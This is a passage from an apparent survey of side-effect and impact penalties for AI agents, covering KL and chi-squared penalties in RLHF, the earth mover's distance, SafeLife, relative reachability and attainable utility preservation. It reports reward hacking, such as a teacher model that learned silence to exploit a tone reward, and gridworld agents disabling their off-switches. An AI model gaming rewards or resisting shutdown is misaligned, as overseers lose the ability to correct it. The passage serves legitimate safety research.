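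But the first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. If harm is heavy-tailed under the baseline, no limit on KL divergence, however strict, bounds expected harm. Action B is a simple case of the same construction, since it moves a small probability onto an extreme outcome. If harm has a maximum, a strict enough KL limit does guarantee low expected harm, but a limit that strict also forbids repainting a wall.

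The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't prove that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, in which case true value might grow too. They also proved that if error and true value are independent, both are light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

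That independence probably does not hold in practice. Suppose the reward model makes large errors on middling answers and none on very good or bad ones. Even if its errors were light-tailed and averaged zero at every level of quality, the highest scores would still go to middling answers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has since proposed a formal treatment that does not assume independence. A statistical review also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still lists the growth of reward errors under training among the field's most important open problems.

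### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used them to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) and 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were mostly close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to its scores on text written by a language model.

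Sampling seldom finds the most extreme outcomes, so the researchers also used an automated search to look for sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence, and it would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. Choosing the better answers among ordinary ones would raise the average reward far more for the same divergence. The theorem requires the opposite of what this sequence offers, namely an enormous reward for little divergence. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it could not rule out a better one.

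Even with light tails, a KL penalty may not be enough. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that as a model moved away from its starting point, its true reward first rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues suspected that errors and true value were not independent, so that answers with large errors tended to be bad. They concluded that the KL penalty alone could not explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

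A light-tailed or bounded reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but a bound can introduce a new error. If designers bound the reward of a stock-trading agent, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Imitators that remain uncertain

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a different weakness, which does not depend on heavy tails. The starting model learns to imitate human text, so developers hope that a new model kept close to it will behave in ways a person might. But the starting model only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose a person would never press a certain button, and the imitator presses it one time in a million. The imitator is an excellent copy by the usual measure, since KL(person‖imitator) is about one millionth. A new model that presses the button as often as the imitator incurs no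 penalty for doing so, although KL(new model‖person) is infinite.

This gap matters most in unfamiliar situations. A careful imitator that has never seen how people act in one can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Training for reward can then make those actions common. Cohen and colleagues argued that this is especially likely with simple behaviours, because a reasoner that favours simple explanations is slow to rule them out. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward can be simple to describe, even when they are dangerous.

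Their main theorem makes this precise for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. Both fit the data from before the event equally well. The second is less probable only because its program is longer, since it must also describe the reward, the event and the target value. That extra length therefore limits the KL penalty for switching to near-optimal behaviour after the event, no matter how the person would have acted.

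The limit does not depend directly on the amount of training data or the length of the agent's future. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compared this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

They also showed that total variation distance would do worse. Under a limit on that distance, only the actions that maximise the reward become more probable, even if the starting policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) copies the trusted person perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out anything the starting policy would never do.

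In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, a model played a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and also served as the teacher's starting model. The teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive a separate model judged the reply's tone to be. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher's design prevented it from exceeding a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, but discarded one of the four because the teacher had learned too little.

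With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and an empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The teacher used most of its nats early on to start the silence, and continuing it took very few. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it pursued the same strategy less successfully.

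GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. A 10-nat budget allows training to turn something the starting model does once in about 22,000 conversations into something it always does. Cohen and colleagues doubted that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. The trained teacher was therefore probably further from human behaviour than from the starting model, which imitates humans.

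The experiment shows that training can exploit an imitator's uncertainty, but nothing dangerous happened. It also did not test whether near-optimal strategies are generally simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The theorem is about an imitator that no one can build.

Cohen and colleagues proposed using a pessimistic imitator instead, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If one of these hypotheses is correct, any policy that stays within a KL budget of this imitator also stays within that budget of the trusted person. The imitator must sometimes ask for help because its probabilities may add up to less than one. The researchers could not test it because they knew of no practical way to build it.

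### Chi-squared divergence over visited states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed two changes to the usual penalty. It would compare the situations an agent reaches as well as its choices, and it would replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(w)²/Q(w) − 1.

This is the average, under P, of the ratio P(w)/Q(w), minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it increases much less when an action makes a rare outcome far more common.

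Their simulation of diabetes treatment shows most clearly why a penalty should compare the states a policy visits rather than its choices. The measured reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step made choices close to those of the starting policy, but over time it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in choices would hardly detect this, while a penalty on changes in the distribution of visited states would detect it. Comparing states also brings the penalty closer to Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, because the states describe the agent's surroundings.

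Laidlaw and colleagues assumed that the measured reward has a correlation r with the true reward under the starting policy. Let G be the gain in true reward and G̃ the gain in measured reward, each in standard deviations under the starting policy. They proved that

G ≥ (1/r) × (G̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)),

where χ² compares the states and actions of the new policy with those of the starting policy. The new policy must not enter any state or take any action that has zero probability under the starting one. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. The theorem does not promise that training can make it positive, and a designer who cannot observe the true reward has to estimate r.

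They tested the penalties in five settings, including a gridworld (a small simulated grid) where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, with each penalty at its best weight.

| Setting | Starting policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
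| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Any of these penalties was far better than none. In the glucose and pandemic settings, most of the further improvement came from comparing states, and switching from KL to chi-squared added less. When the penalty compared states without actions, KL did better than chi-squared in the traffic and pandemic settings. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions, and chi-squared had only a small advantage.

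Chi-squared divergence correctly ranks the two actions in the wall-and-catastrophe example, giving A a score of 49 and B a score of about a million. These scores are the expected ratios from Armstrong and Levinstein's undetectability measure, minus one, so they have the same limitations. B would score almost nothing if the catastrophe were more likely under the baseline, and a harmless event can score as high as the deaths.

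The χ² divergence does give a better guarantee than total variation distance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected extra harm is at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of harm under the baseline. In the example, σ is about 10,000. The bound for B is about ten million, which matches its actual extra harm. The bound for A is 70,000, compared with 9.8 billion under total variation distance. But σ depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, and the designers would have to know that probability. To guarantee less than one unit of extra harm, they would also need to keep χ² below 10⁻⁸, which still forbids A.

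### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generalises the case for stronger penalties using Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of one plus chi-squared, and as the order grows without limit, the measure becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities. The paper proves that for any order above 1, limiting the divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, though not for tails as heavy as the 1/x³ in the earlier example.

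To test this, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards made heavy-tailed by raising the scores to powers of up to 10. They used a stronger reward model, which took no part in the training, as a proxy for true quality. With the KL penalty, the scores it gave rose and then collapsed as training continued. With higher-order penalties, they usually rose and levelled off.

In a second experiment, where the heavy tails were not created artificially, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find token sequences that exploited a reward model. The rewards developed heavier tails under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties. This qualifies the reassuring measurements by Kwa and colleagues, because a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text may not stay light-tailed when a model is trained to exploit it. But all the runs used the same penalty weight, and Rényi divergence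 never decreases as the order rises, so some of the Rényi penalties' advantage may have come from being stronger overall. The experiment also measured true quality only with another reward model.

Chi-squared divergence has not always performed well. *SpatialThinker* (2025) compared penalties while training a model to reason about images and found that chi-squared did worse than both KL and no penalty on several tasks, especially judging depth and distance. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) kept the assumption of a correlated reward but trained against every reward with the given correlation instead of just one. It reported better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues.

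Evidence on the ordinary KL penalty is also mixed. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training with a KL penalty raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 26.3% to 52.8%, although the paper's alternative method did better. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and the models exploited their judge to a similar degree at every weight. The quality of the reward seems to matter a great deal. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the penalty helped greatly with an ordinary reward model, but that a model trained with a deliberately pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty.

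Some developers have dropped the penalty. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) removed it from a system for training models to reason, on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point. DAPO gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes removal as a position taken in some recent work, while the dominant training method for such tasks still includes the penalty.

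A reward that can only be 1 or −1 has no heavy tail, so the construction in *Catastrophic Goodhart* does not apply to it. But the reward depends only on the final answer. If a model reaches correct answers by a method that has a small chance of causing serious harm, neither the reward nor a KL penalty would count against that method.

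## Measuring how far apart the possible worlds are

Overlap measures and KL penalties miss rare catastrophes because they leave out how different the outcomes are. The direct remedy is for designers to specify a ground distance d(v, w), a number for how different any two worlds v and w are. The penalty then depends on both how much probability an action moves and how far, so a 0.1% chance of an enormous change can outweigh the certainty of a small one.

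### The earth mover's distance

The usual way to combine the amount and the distance is the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* defines it as the least total work needed to turn one distribution into another.

The earth mover's distance treats a probability distribution as heaps of earth, one for each possible world, with each heap weighing as much as that world's probability. The baseline distribution Q and the distribution P under an action are two arrangements of the same earth. Moving some earth takes work equal to its weight times the distance it travels. There are usually many ways to rearrange Q into P, and the earth mover's distance is the least total work needed to do it.

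Formally, a plan T lists the amount of probability T(v, w) that moves from each world v to each world w. No amount is negative, the amounts leaving v add up to Q(v), and the amounts arriving at w add up to P(w). Then

EMD(P, Q) = min_T Σ T(v, w) d(v, w).

In the wall-and-catastrophe example, suppose the ground distance between two outcomes is the difference in their harms. The repainted wall is then at distance 1 from "nothing changes", and the deaths of billions are at distance 10¹⁰. Action A moves a probability of 0.98 over a distance of 1, so it scores 0.98. Action B moves a probability of 0.001 over a distance of 10¹⁰, so it scores 10⁷. The scores now match the expected extra harm of each action.

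This also makes μ, the weight on the penalty, much easier to set. If finishing the task is worth 1, A beats doing nothing when μ is below about 1.02, while B does so only when μ is below 10⁻⁷. Any value in between allows the repainting and prevents the gamble. Designers who start with a high μ and gradually lower it would see the AI repaint a wall long before it risked a catastrophe, whereas with total variation distance the AI would choose B first.

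Total variation distance is the earth mover's distance when every pair of different worlds is at distance 1, because the cost of a plan is then the amount of probability it moves. It therefore has a built-in ground distance on which every change is the same size. Other ground distances can make the deaths of billions a larger change than a feather landing on a windowsill. If the feather is at distance 0.01, B's score falls from ten million to 0.00001.

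The earth mover's distance also avoids a fault in Armstrong and Levinstein's largest-difference penalty, which extra variables can weaken. However many coin tosses the designers add to the list, the plan with the least total change leaves them as they are and changes only the wall, so A still scores 0.98.

### A guarantee that takes size into account

A theorem by the mathematicians Leonid Kantorovich and Gennady Rubinstein gives a second formula for the same number, its dual form:

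EMD(P, Q) = max_f Σ f(w) (P(w) − Q(w)).

Here f can be any function that scores worlds, provided that the scores of two worlds v and w never differ by more than the ground distance d(v, w) between them. The sum is the difference between the expected score under the action and under the baseline, and the earth mover's distance is the largest such difference over all such f.

By the theorem, no scoring rule of this kind can produce a gap larger than the cost of any plan, because moving a probability of 0.001 from v to w changes the expected score by at most 0.001 × d(v, w). The theorem also states that some rule produces a gap exactly equal to the lowest cost of any plan, which is harder to see. In the example, that rule is harm itself, which gives 0.98 for A and 10⁷ for B.

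The dual form shows why the size of a side effect now matters. Total variation distance uses the same formula, except that no two worlds can differ in score by more than 1, so the deaths of billions can add no more to the gap than a coat of paint can. With the ground distance in the example, the score f can reach 10¹⁰ at the catastrophe.

Earth mover's distance (EMD) also gives designers a better guarantee than total variation distance. If the difference in real harm between any two worlds is at most K times the ground distance between them, an action's expected extra harm is at most K × EMD. In the example K is 1, so the bound for A is 0.98, compared with 9.8 billion under total variation distance. A hard limit of 10 would allow A and rule out B, which exceeds it by a factor of a million. Designers would have to decide only how much two worlds could differ in value, not which is better.

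A distance penalty ignores which worlds are better, so it penalizes preventing a disaster as much as causing one. If the baseline gave a 0.1% chance of billions of deaths and an action cut that chance to one in a trillion, the action would also score 10⁷. In the 2018 forum post *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout lists this symmetry among the faults of distance penalties, quoting Krakovna's point that such a penalty treats breaking a vase and saving one alike.

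### The house and its owner

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed using the earth mover's distance as an impact penalty. The penalty compares the policy the AI is considering with a "null policy" of doing nothing. The AI learns a model of how the world changes, predicts a few key features of the world under each policy, and measures the distance between the two predicted distributions. People could choose the features by hand, or the AI could derive them from its model.

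Taylor and colleagues credited the general idea to Armstrong and Levinstein, whose paper never names the earth mover's distance. Armstrong and Levinstein came closest when they discussed comparing the means, variances and peaks of two forecasts. They remarked that these depend on an underlying metric on the set of worlds, and hoped that the comparison would give similar results under many natural metrics. Their main formulas use no metric. Taylor and colleagues gave the earth mover's distance as one example of a suitable divergence, but they did not argue for it over the others or mention rare catastrophes.

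The penalty also covers the effects people want. Suppose an operator asks an AI to build a house with low impact. The operator would normally live in it for years, which would affect their career and the local economy. These effects add to the distance from a world with no house, so the AI could lower its penalty by building the house and keeping the operator out. The problem gets worse with larger goals. *Low impact* describes an AI that cures cancer and then offsets this by keeping the world's annual death statistics constant.

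This incentive is stronger under the earth mover's distance, which counts the size of a change. Every further consequence can add to the score, so the AI has a reason to prevent each one. Under total variation distance, a family moving into a new house would add nothing to the score, because the house alone would already have put the world in a different cell.

Taylor and colleagues suggested using the causal structure of the AI's model to separate these effects. Follow-on effects are those that achieving the goal itself causes, such as the operator having somewhere to live. The AI would look for a policy that has the follow-on effects of a finished house and few other effects. It would gain nothing by locking the door, because the operator's life in the house would no longer count against it.

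They acknowledged that follow-on effects are only roughly the same as intended ones. The house later collapsing because of a bad design would be a follow-on effect nobody wanted, whereas the operator would accept spending money on materials, which is not a follow-on effect. They therefore also wanted the AI to ask the operator about possible effects. The distinction matters for rare catastrophes because a finished product can cause one. If a cancer cure had a 0.1% chance of turning into a deadly infection, the deaths would be follow-on effects of the cure, so exempting such effects would remove the deaths from the penalty.

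### Comparing forecasts or pairs of outcomes

The reference article *low impact* considers a different way to use distance, the expected distance between outcomes:

E‖(o | π₀) − (o | π_k)‖.

Here π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, π_k is the policy under consideration, and o is the outcome. The formula pairs an outcome under one policy with an outcome under the other, measures the distance between them, and averages over the pairs. Naiff and Goel wrote a penalty of the same kind for Armstrong and Levinstein's variables. The earth mover's distance instead compares the two forecasts as wholes, using the pairing of outcomes that gives the lowest average distance.

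Both approaches rank B far above A in the wall-and-catastrophe example, but they can disagree when the world is chaotic. In the earlier example of the hurricane and the hundred stretches of coast, suppose the distance between two outcomes is the number of stretches between the hurricane's landing places. Each stretch has the same 1% chance with the AI on or off, so no probability has to move and the earth mover's distance is zero. But if the landing places with and without the AI are independent, the expected distance is about 33 stretches.

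Now suppose the AI deliberately steers the hurricane to stretch 50. Both measures give this a score of 25, the average distance from stretch 50 to where the hurricane would otherwise have landed. The expected distance therefore penalises deliberate steering less than an accidental disturbance, while the earth mover's distance penalises only the steering.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses the earth mover's distance to measure side effects in a small but chaotic environment. The environment is a set of grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. An agent moves around the grid, adding or removing living cells next to it. It earns three points for each living cell it creates in a marked goal area and one point for each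 unwanted red cell it removes.

The grids also contain green patterns, which are worth no points and collapse easily if the agent disturbs them. The benchmark measures how much of the green the agent disrupts while pursuing points. Some levels add "spawners", which randomly create living cells, producing constantly changing yellow patterns.

Because of this randomness, the grid could have reached different states without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley ran each level without the agent for as long as the agent's attempt had lasted, then recorded the next 1,000 states. They also recorded 1,000 states after the agent had finished its attempt. For each type of cell, they mapped how often it occupied each square in each set, then calculated the earth mover's distance between the two maps.

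The ground distance between two squares was tanh(s/5), where s is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them. Moving a cell one step adds about 0.20 to the total distance, moving it five steps adds 0.76, and no move adds more than 1. If one map contains more living cells than the other, each extra cell adds 1, so destroying a pattern counts the same as moving it very far away. The distance between two fields of random cells with similar densities is close to zero. Two runs without any agent still differed by about 10% of the number of random cells, because 1,000 states give only an estimate. This error shrinks as the number of states grows.

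The agents did not train on this measure, because they would then have learned to satisfy the test. Some trained with a simpler penalty, λ, for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives average results over 100 levels, each played ten times, as a fraction of the highest possible value.

| Task | Penalty λ | Task performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
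| Create patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Create patterns, no spawners | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Create patterns, no spawners | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove patterns, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove patterns, spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove patterns, spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

In levels without spawners, the simple penalty reduced side effects but also lowered performance somewhat. With spawners, it led agents to destroy the yellow patterns, because those patterns kept moving the grid away from its starting state. The yellow score, measured with the earth mover's distance, was 0.09 for agents without a penalty, about what sampling error alone would produce, and 0.91 for agents with a penalty of 0.5. The measure could therefore distinguish destruction from constant random change, which a comparison with a single state could not have done.

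None of the tasks that Wainwright and Eckersley describe includes a rare large loss. They test whether agents can preserve a static environment, work safely near random patterns, and choose to disturb patterns that will recover over patterns that won't. The grid has 676 squares, so even the worst outcome is only a few hundred times as bad as losing one cell. The procedure would probably also miss a rare loss, because the 1,000 states come from successive moments of one run. If an agent destroyed everything in one run out of a thousand, nearly every comparison would look normal. The average side effect would rise by at most 0.001, while individual scores typically varied by about 0.2.

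### Choosing the ground distance

Action B received the right score earlier because the distances came straight from the table of harms. Designers who had such a table could penalise expected harm directly. The earth mover's distance is more useful if they can find a ground distance that is easier to specify than harm but still puts catastrophes far from the baseline. The ground distance would also have to be a general formula, since thirty yes-or-no variables produce over 10¹⁷ pairs of cells, too many to list individually.

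A physical quantity would avoid human values altogether. One candidate is the amount of matter that differs in position between two worlds, multiplied by how far it has moved. This measure runs into what Naiff and Goel call the orbit imbalance problem, the earlier case of the slightly unbalanced Earth and the shifted planetary orbits. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and all living people together about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms. Moving the planet by one metre would count several hundred thousand times as much as carrying every human body to the other side of the world. An agent trying to keep this measure small would accept human extinction if that helped it keep the planets on course.

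Counting the particles an action affects fails for a different reason. Yudkowsky pointed out that a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, and that every sneeze has a slight gravitational effect on atoms in distant galaxies. Every action would therefore get the same enormous score. Adding up how far the atoms are likely to move doesn't help if the world contains even one chaotic process, because even a sneeze will eventually change the weather and so move a huge number of atoms.

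The earth mover's distance partly answers the objection about sneezes because it compares forecasts, as the overlap measures do, and a sneeze hardly changes a forecast. But atoms still aren't a good unit. TurnTrout noted that random effects across the universe would dominate any total of particle movements, and that nothing connects such a total to events on Earth.

Designers could instead add up changes in a long list of variables, such as air pressure and stock prices. They would then have to decide how to weigh a change in air pressure against a change in stock prices, and the AI could exploit their choices. *low impact versus low side effects* gives the example of an AI whose easiest way to approach a desired world is to take control of every human brain. It would do worse on a few variables and better on the rest. Armstrong's defenders wanted one changed variable to count as much as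 a million partly to prevent such trades, and a distance that adds up changes loses that protection.

Capping the distance between worlds can stop a tiny chance of a vast change from dominating the score and making the agent refuse to act, but it can also make the penalty for a rare catastrophe too small. SafeLife caps the distance between squares, but the total can still grow with the number of cells lost. If designers cap the distance between whole worlds at 1, the harm of one repainted wall, the measure becomes total variation distance again and B scores 0.001. For B to score as high as A, the cap must be at least 980. If the chance of the same catastrophe were one in a million, the cap would have to be at least 980,000. The choice of cap therefore determines which catastrophes are too unlikely to receive a large penalty.

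*All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) studied a distance penalty that depends only on the agent's final impact. Roughly, at each step the total penalty rises by any increase in the agent's distance from the baseline and falls by any decrease, so temporary changes cancel out. This suits a robot that opens a door and closes it behind itself. But a food shortage that ended before the final state would be penalized only for its lasting effects.

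Naiff and Goel concluded that a useful distance has to reflect what people care about, but argued that it would still be easier to learn than human values. Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland was a large change but disagree about whether it was good. Where people disagree about the size of a change, designers could use the largest distance anyone assigns. The dual form supports this, because limiting the resulting penalty would limit expected harm as each of those people judges it. However, the AI would have less freedom, since one person's strong reaction could lead to a very large penalty for a harmless change.

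They also argued that a distance needs to be accurate mainly for small changes, because the agent should stay close to the baseline anyway. This is reasonable when the agent knows what its action will do, since any large distance would rule out an action that is certain to cause a catastrophe. The argument fails for gambles, because the penalty multiplies the distance by a small probability. If a learned distance put the deaths of billions at 500 instead of 10¹⁰, B would score 0.5 and the AI would again prefer it to A.

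TurnTrout tried to base the penalty on familiar objects. The designers list permitted changes, and the agent is penalized for any other change in its beliefs about what each object is, such as a vase becoming a pile of shards. In 100 randomly generated grids, an agent with this penalty reached every goal without side effects at reasonable levels of sensor noise, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. TurnTrout also proposed replacing the fixed categories with distances in a space learned by a neural network, where similar objects should lie close together, but did not test it.

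TurnTrout acknowledges that the penalty would not register someone wiping a hard drive with a magnet, because the drive would still be a hard drive. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* lists other events that barely change which objects exist but matter greatly to the person involved, including being locked in a room, going blind and losing much of one's memory. They matter because of what the person can no longer do, and penalties based on goals and abilities start from this idea.

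## Measuring the effect on goals and abilities

If impact is a change in what people or agents can achieve, a penalty needs a list of goals rather than a distance between worlds. The choice of goals affects the result as much as the choice of ground distance did.

### A penalty over many utility functions

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed an early version in the same paper as their largest-difference penalty. They reasoned that if an AI has a large impact, learning whether it came on should tell you more about the things you might care about than an ordinary fact would. To measure this, they used a large set U of utility functions, each of which scores every world by how well it serves some goal. The penalty is

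R = max |E(u | S, X) − E(u | S, ¬X)|.

Here E(u | S, X) is the expected score when the AI is on and the facts in S hold. The maximum covers every function u in U and every set of facts S from a long list.

Without the facts, only the two forecasts matter. If P is the forecast with the AI on and Q the forecast with it off, the penalty becomes

R = max_u |Σ u(w) (P(w) − Q(w))|.

This has the same form as the dual formula for the earth mover's distance, so the choice of U determines what R measures. If U contains every function whose scores for any two outcomes differ by no more than the ground distance between them, R is the earth mover's distance. If U contains every function with scores between 0 and 1, R is the total variation distance. If U contains only human concerns, R measures the expected change in what people value. These connections follow from the formula, though Armstrong and Levinstein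 did not draw them.

The table applies five choices of U to the wall-and-catastrophe example.

| Functions in U | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Every function with scores from 0 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.001 |
| Every function limited by the ground distance | 0.98 | 10,000,000 |
| Harm alone, in units of one repainted wall | 0.98 | 10,000,000 |
| Harm alone, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.001 |
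| Rescaled harm, plus a function that scores only the wall's colour | 0.98 | 0.001 |

The last two rows show a problem with units. Doubling every score in a utility function leaves the goal unchanged, so designers have to choose how to compare functions. Putting every function on a scale from 0 to 1 ranks the actions correctly when the only function measures harm. But R takes the largest difference, so adding one function that depends only on the wall's colour reverses the ranking.

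Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to add functions like this. They suggested that the AI, or another superintelligence, could select a class of functions likely to contain the goals people have or might have. Designers would then add a variety of others, in case the first set had unnoticed weaknesses, but would have to leave out any function that depends directly on whether the AI is on. Each addition can raise the penalty but never lower it, and if all the functions share a scale from 0 to 1, the additions move the penalty towards total variation distance.

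Including the facts changes the scores. Suppose the list of facts includes whether an alarm sounds, and the alarm always sounds when billions die and one time in a million otherwise. If it sounds, the chance that billions have died is 99.9% after B, but only about one in a million under the baseline. A function with scores between 0 and 1 can therefore give B a penalty of 0.999. But an equally reliable feather detector would give the same penalty to an action that raised the chance of a feather landing on the windowsill from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. With enough facts on the list, almost any action that makes something rare more likely would score close to the maximum.

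### Relative reachability

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compares how well goals are likely to turn out. Later penalties compare how well an agent could achieve them if it tried. Krakovna and colleagues started with the simplest goals, each of which is to reach one particular state of the environment. They defined the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = max_π E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Reachability is close to 1 if the agent can get there quickly and 0 if it can never get there. When γ is exactly 1, the time taken doesn't matter, and reachability is the agent's best chance of ever arriving.

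One possible penalty is 1 − reach(s, s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. It rises to its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent making an omelette. Once the agent has broken an egg, setting the kitchen on fire doesn't increase its penalty.

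Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states z:

d(s, s′) = (1/n) Σ_z max(reach(s′, z) − reach(s, z), 0),

where n is the number of states. A burnt kitchen makes far more states unreachable than a broken egg, so it gets a larger penalty. States that become easier to reach add nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the two penalties in a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's path. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways and can later push it back. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because after pushing the box back it would be standing on the other side of it. The simple penalty was therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent always took the short one. With relative reachability, it nearly always took the safe one, averaging near 1 over 20 runs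 on a scale where the unsafe route scores 0 and the safe route scores 1.

The 2020 paper argued that reachability matters because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If it breaks the vase now, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The method rewards the agent for being able to complete a random future task, and gives full credit if it can do as well as an agent that had followed the baseline. In environments without randomness, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

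Exact relative reachability is practical only in very small environments, because it requires computing the reachability between every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a representative sample of states instead.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals of any kind. Turner also wrote, as TurnTrout, the forum posts that criticised measures based on objects and particles. The paper treats AI design as a repeated process in which designers give the agent a goal, notice mistakes and correct the goal. A correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what it would need to achieve the corrected goal. Nobody knows in advance what that goal will be, but an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will probably preserve its ability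 to pursue the right one.

Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary goals R₁, R₂ and so on. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. The penalty compares this with the value of doing nothing, written ∅:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The agent's score is its task reward minus λ times this penalty. Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explained why using the example of an agent that expects its designers to switch it off. If the agent avoids shutdown, it keeps all its abilities, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

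Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary goals at random, usually 30 at a time, and tested the agent in five gridworlds. AUP got the best outcome in all five, and relative reachability in three. The relative reachability agent disabled its off-switch in one gridworld. In another, it put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, which the inaction baseline encourages. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalised gains, so the results don't show that random goals are a better basis for the penalty than reachable states.

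As few as five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. If the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, the designers would have needed a huge number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". Turner and colleagues concluded that different goals tend to depend on the same things.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, the chaotic grid puzzles described earlier, with a single auxiliary goal. A neural network compressed each view of the grid into one number, and the goal was to make that number large. The table compares AUP with an agent trained without a penalty. Side effects here mean damage to the green patterns.

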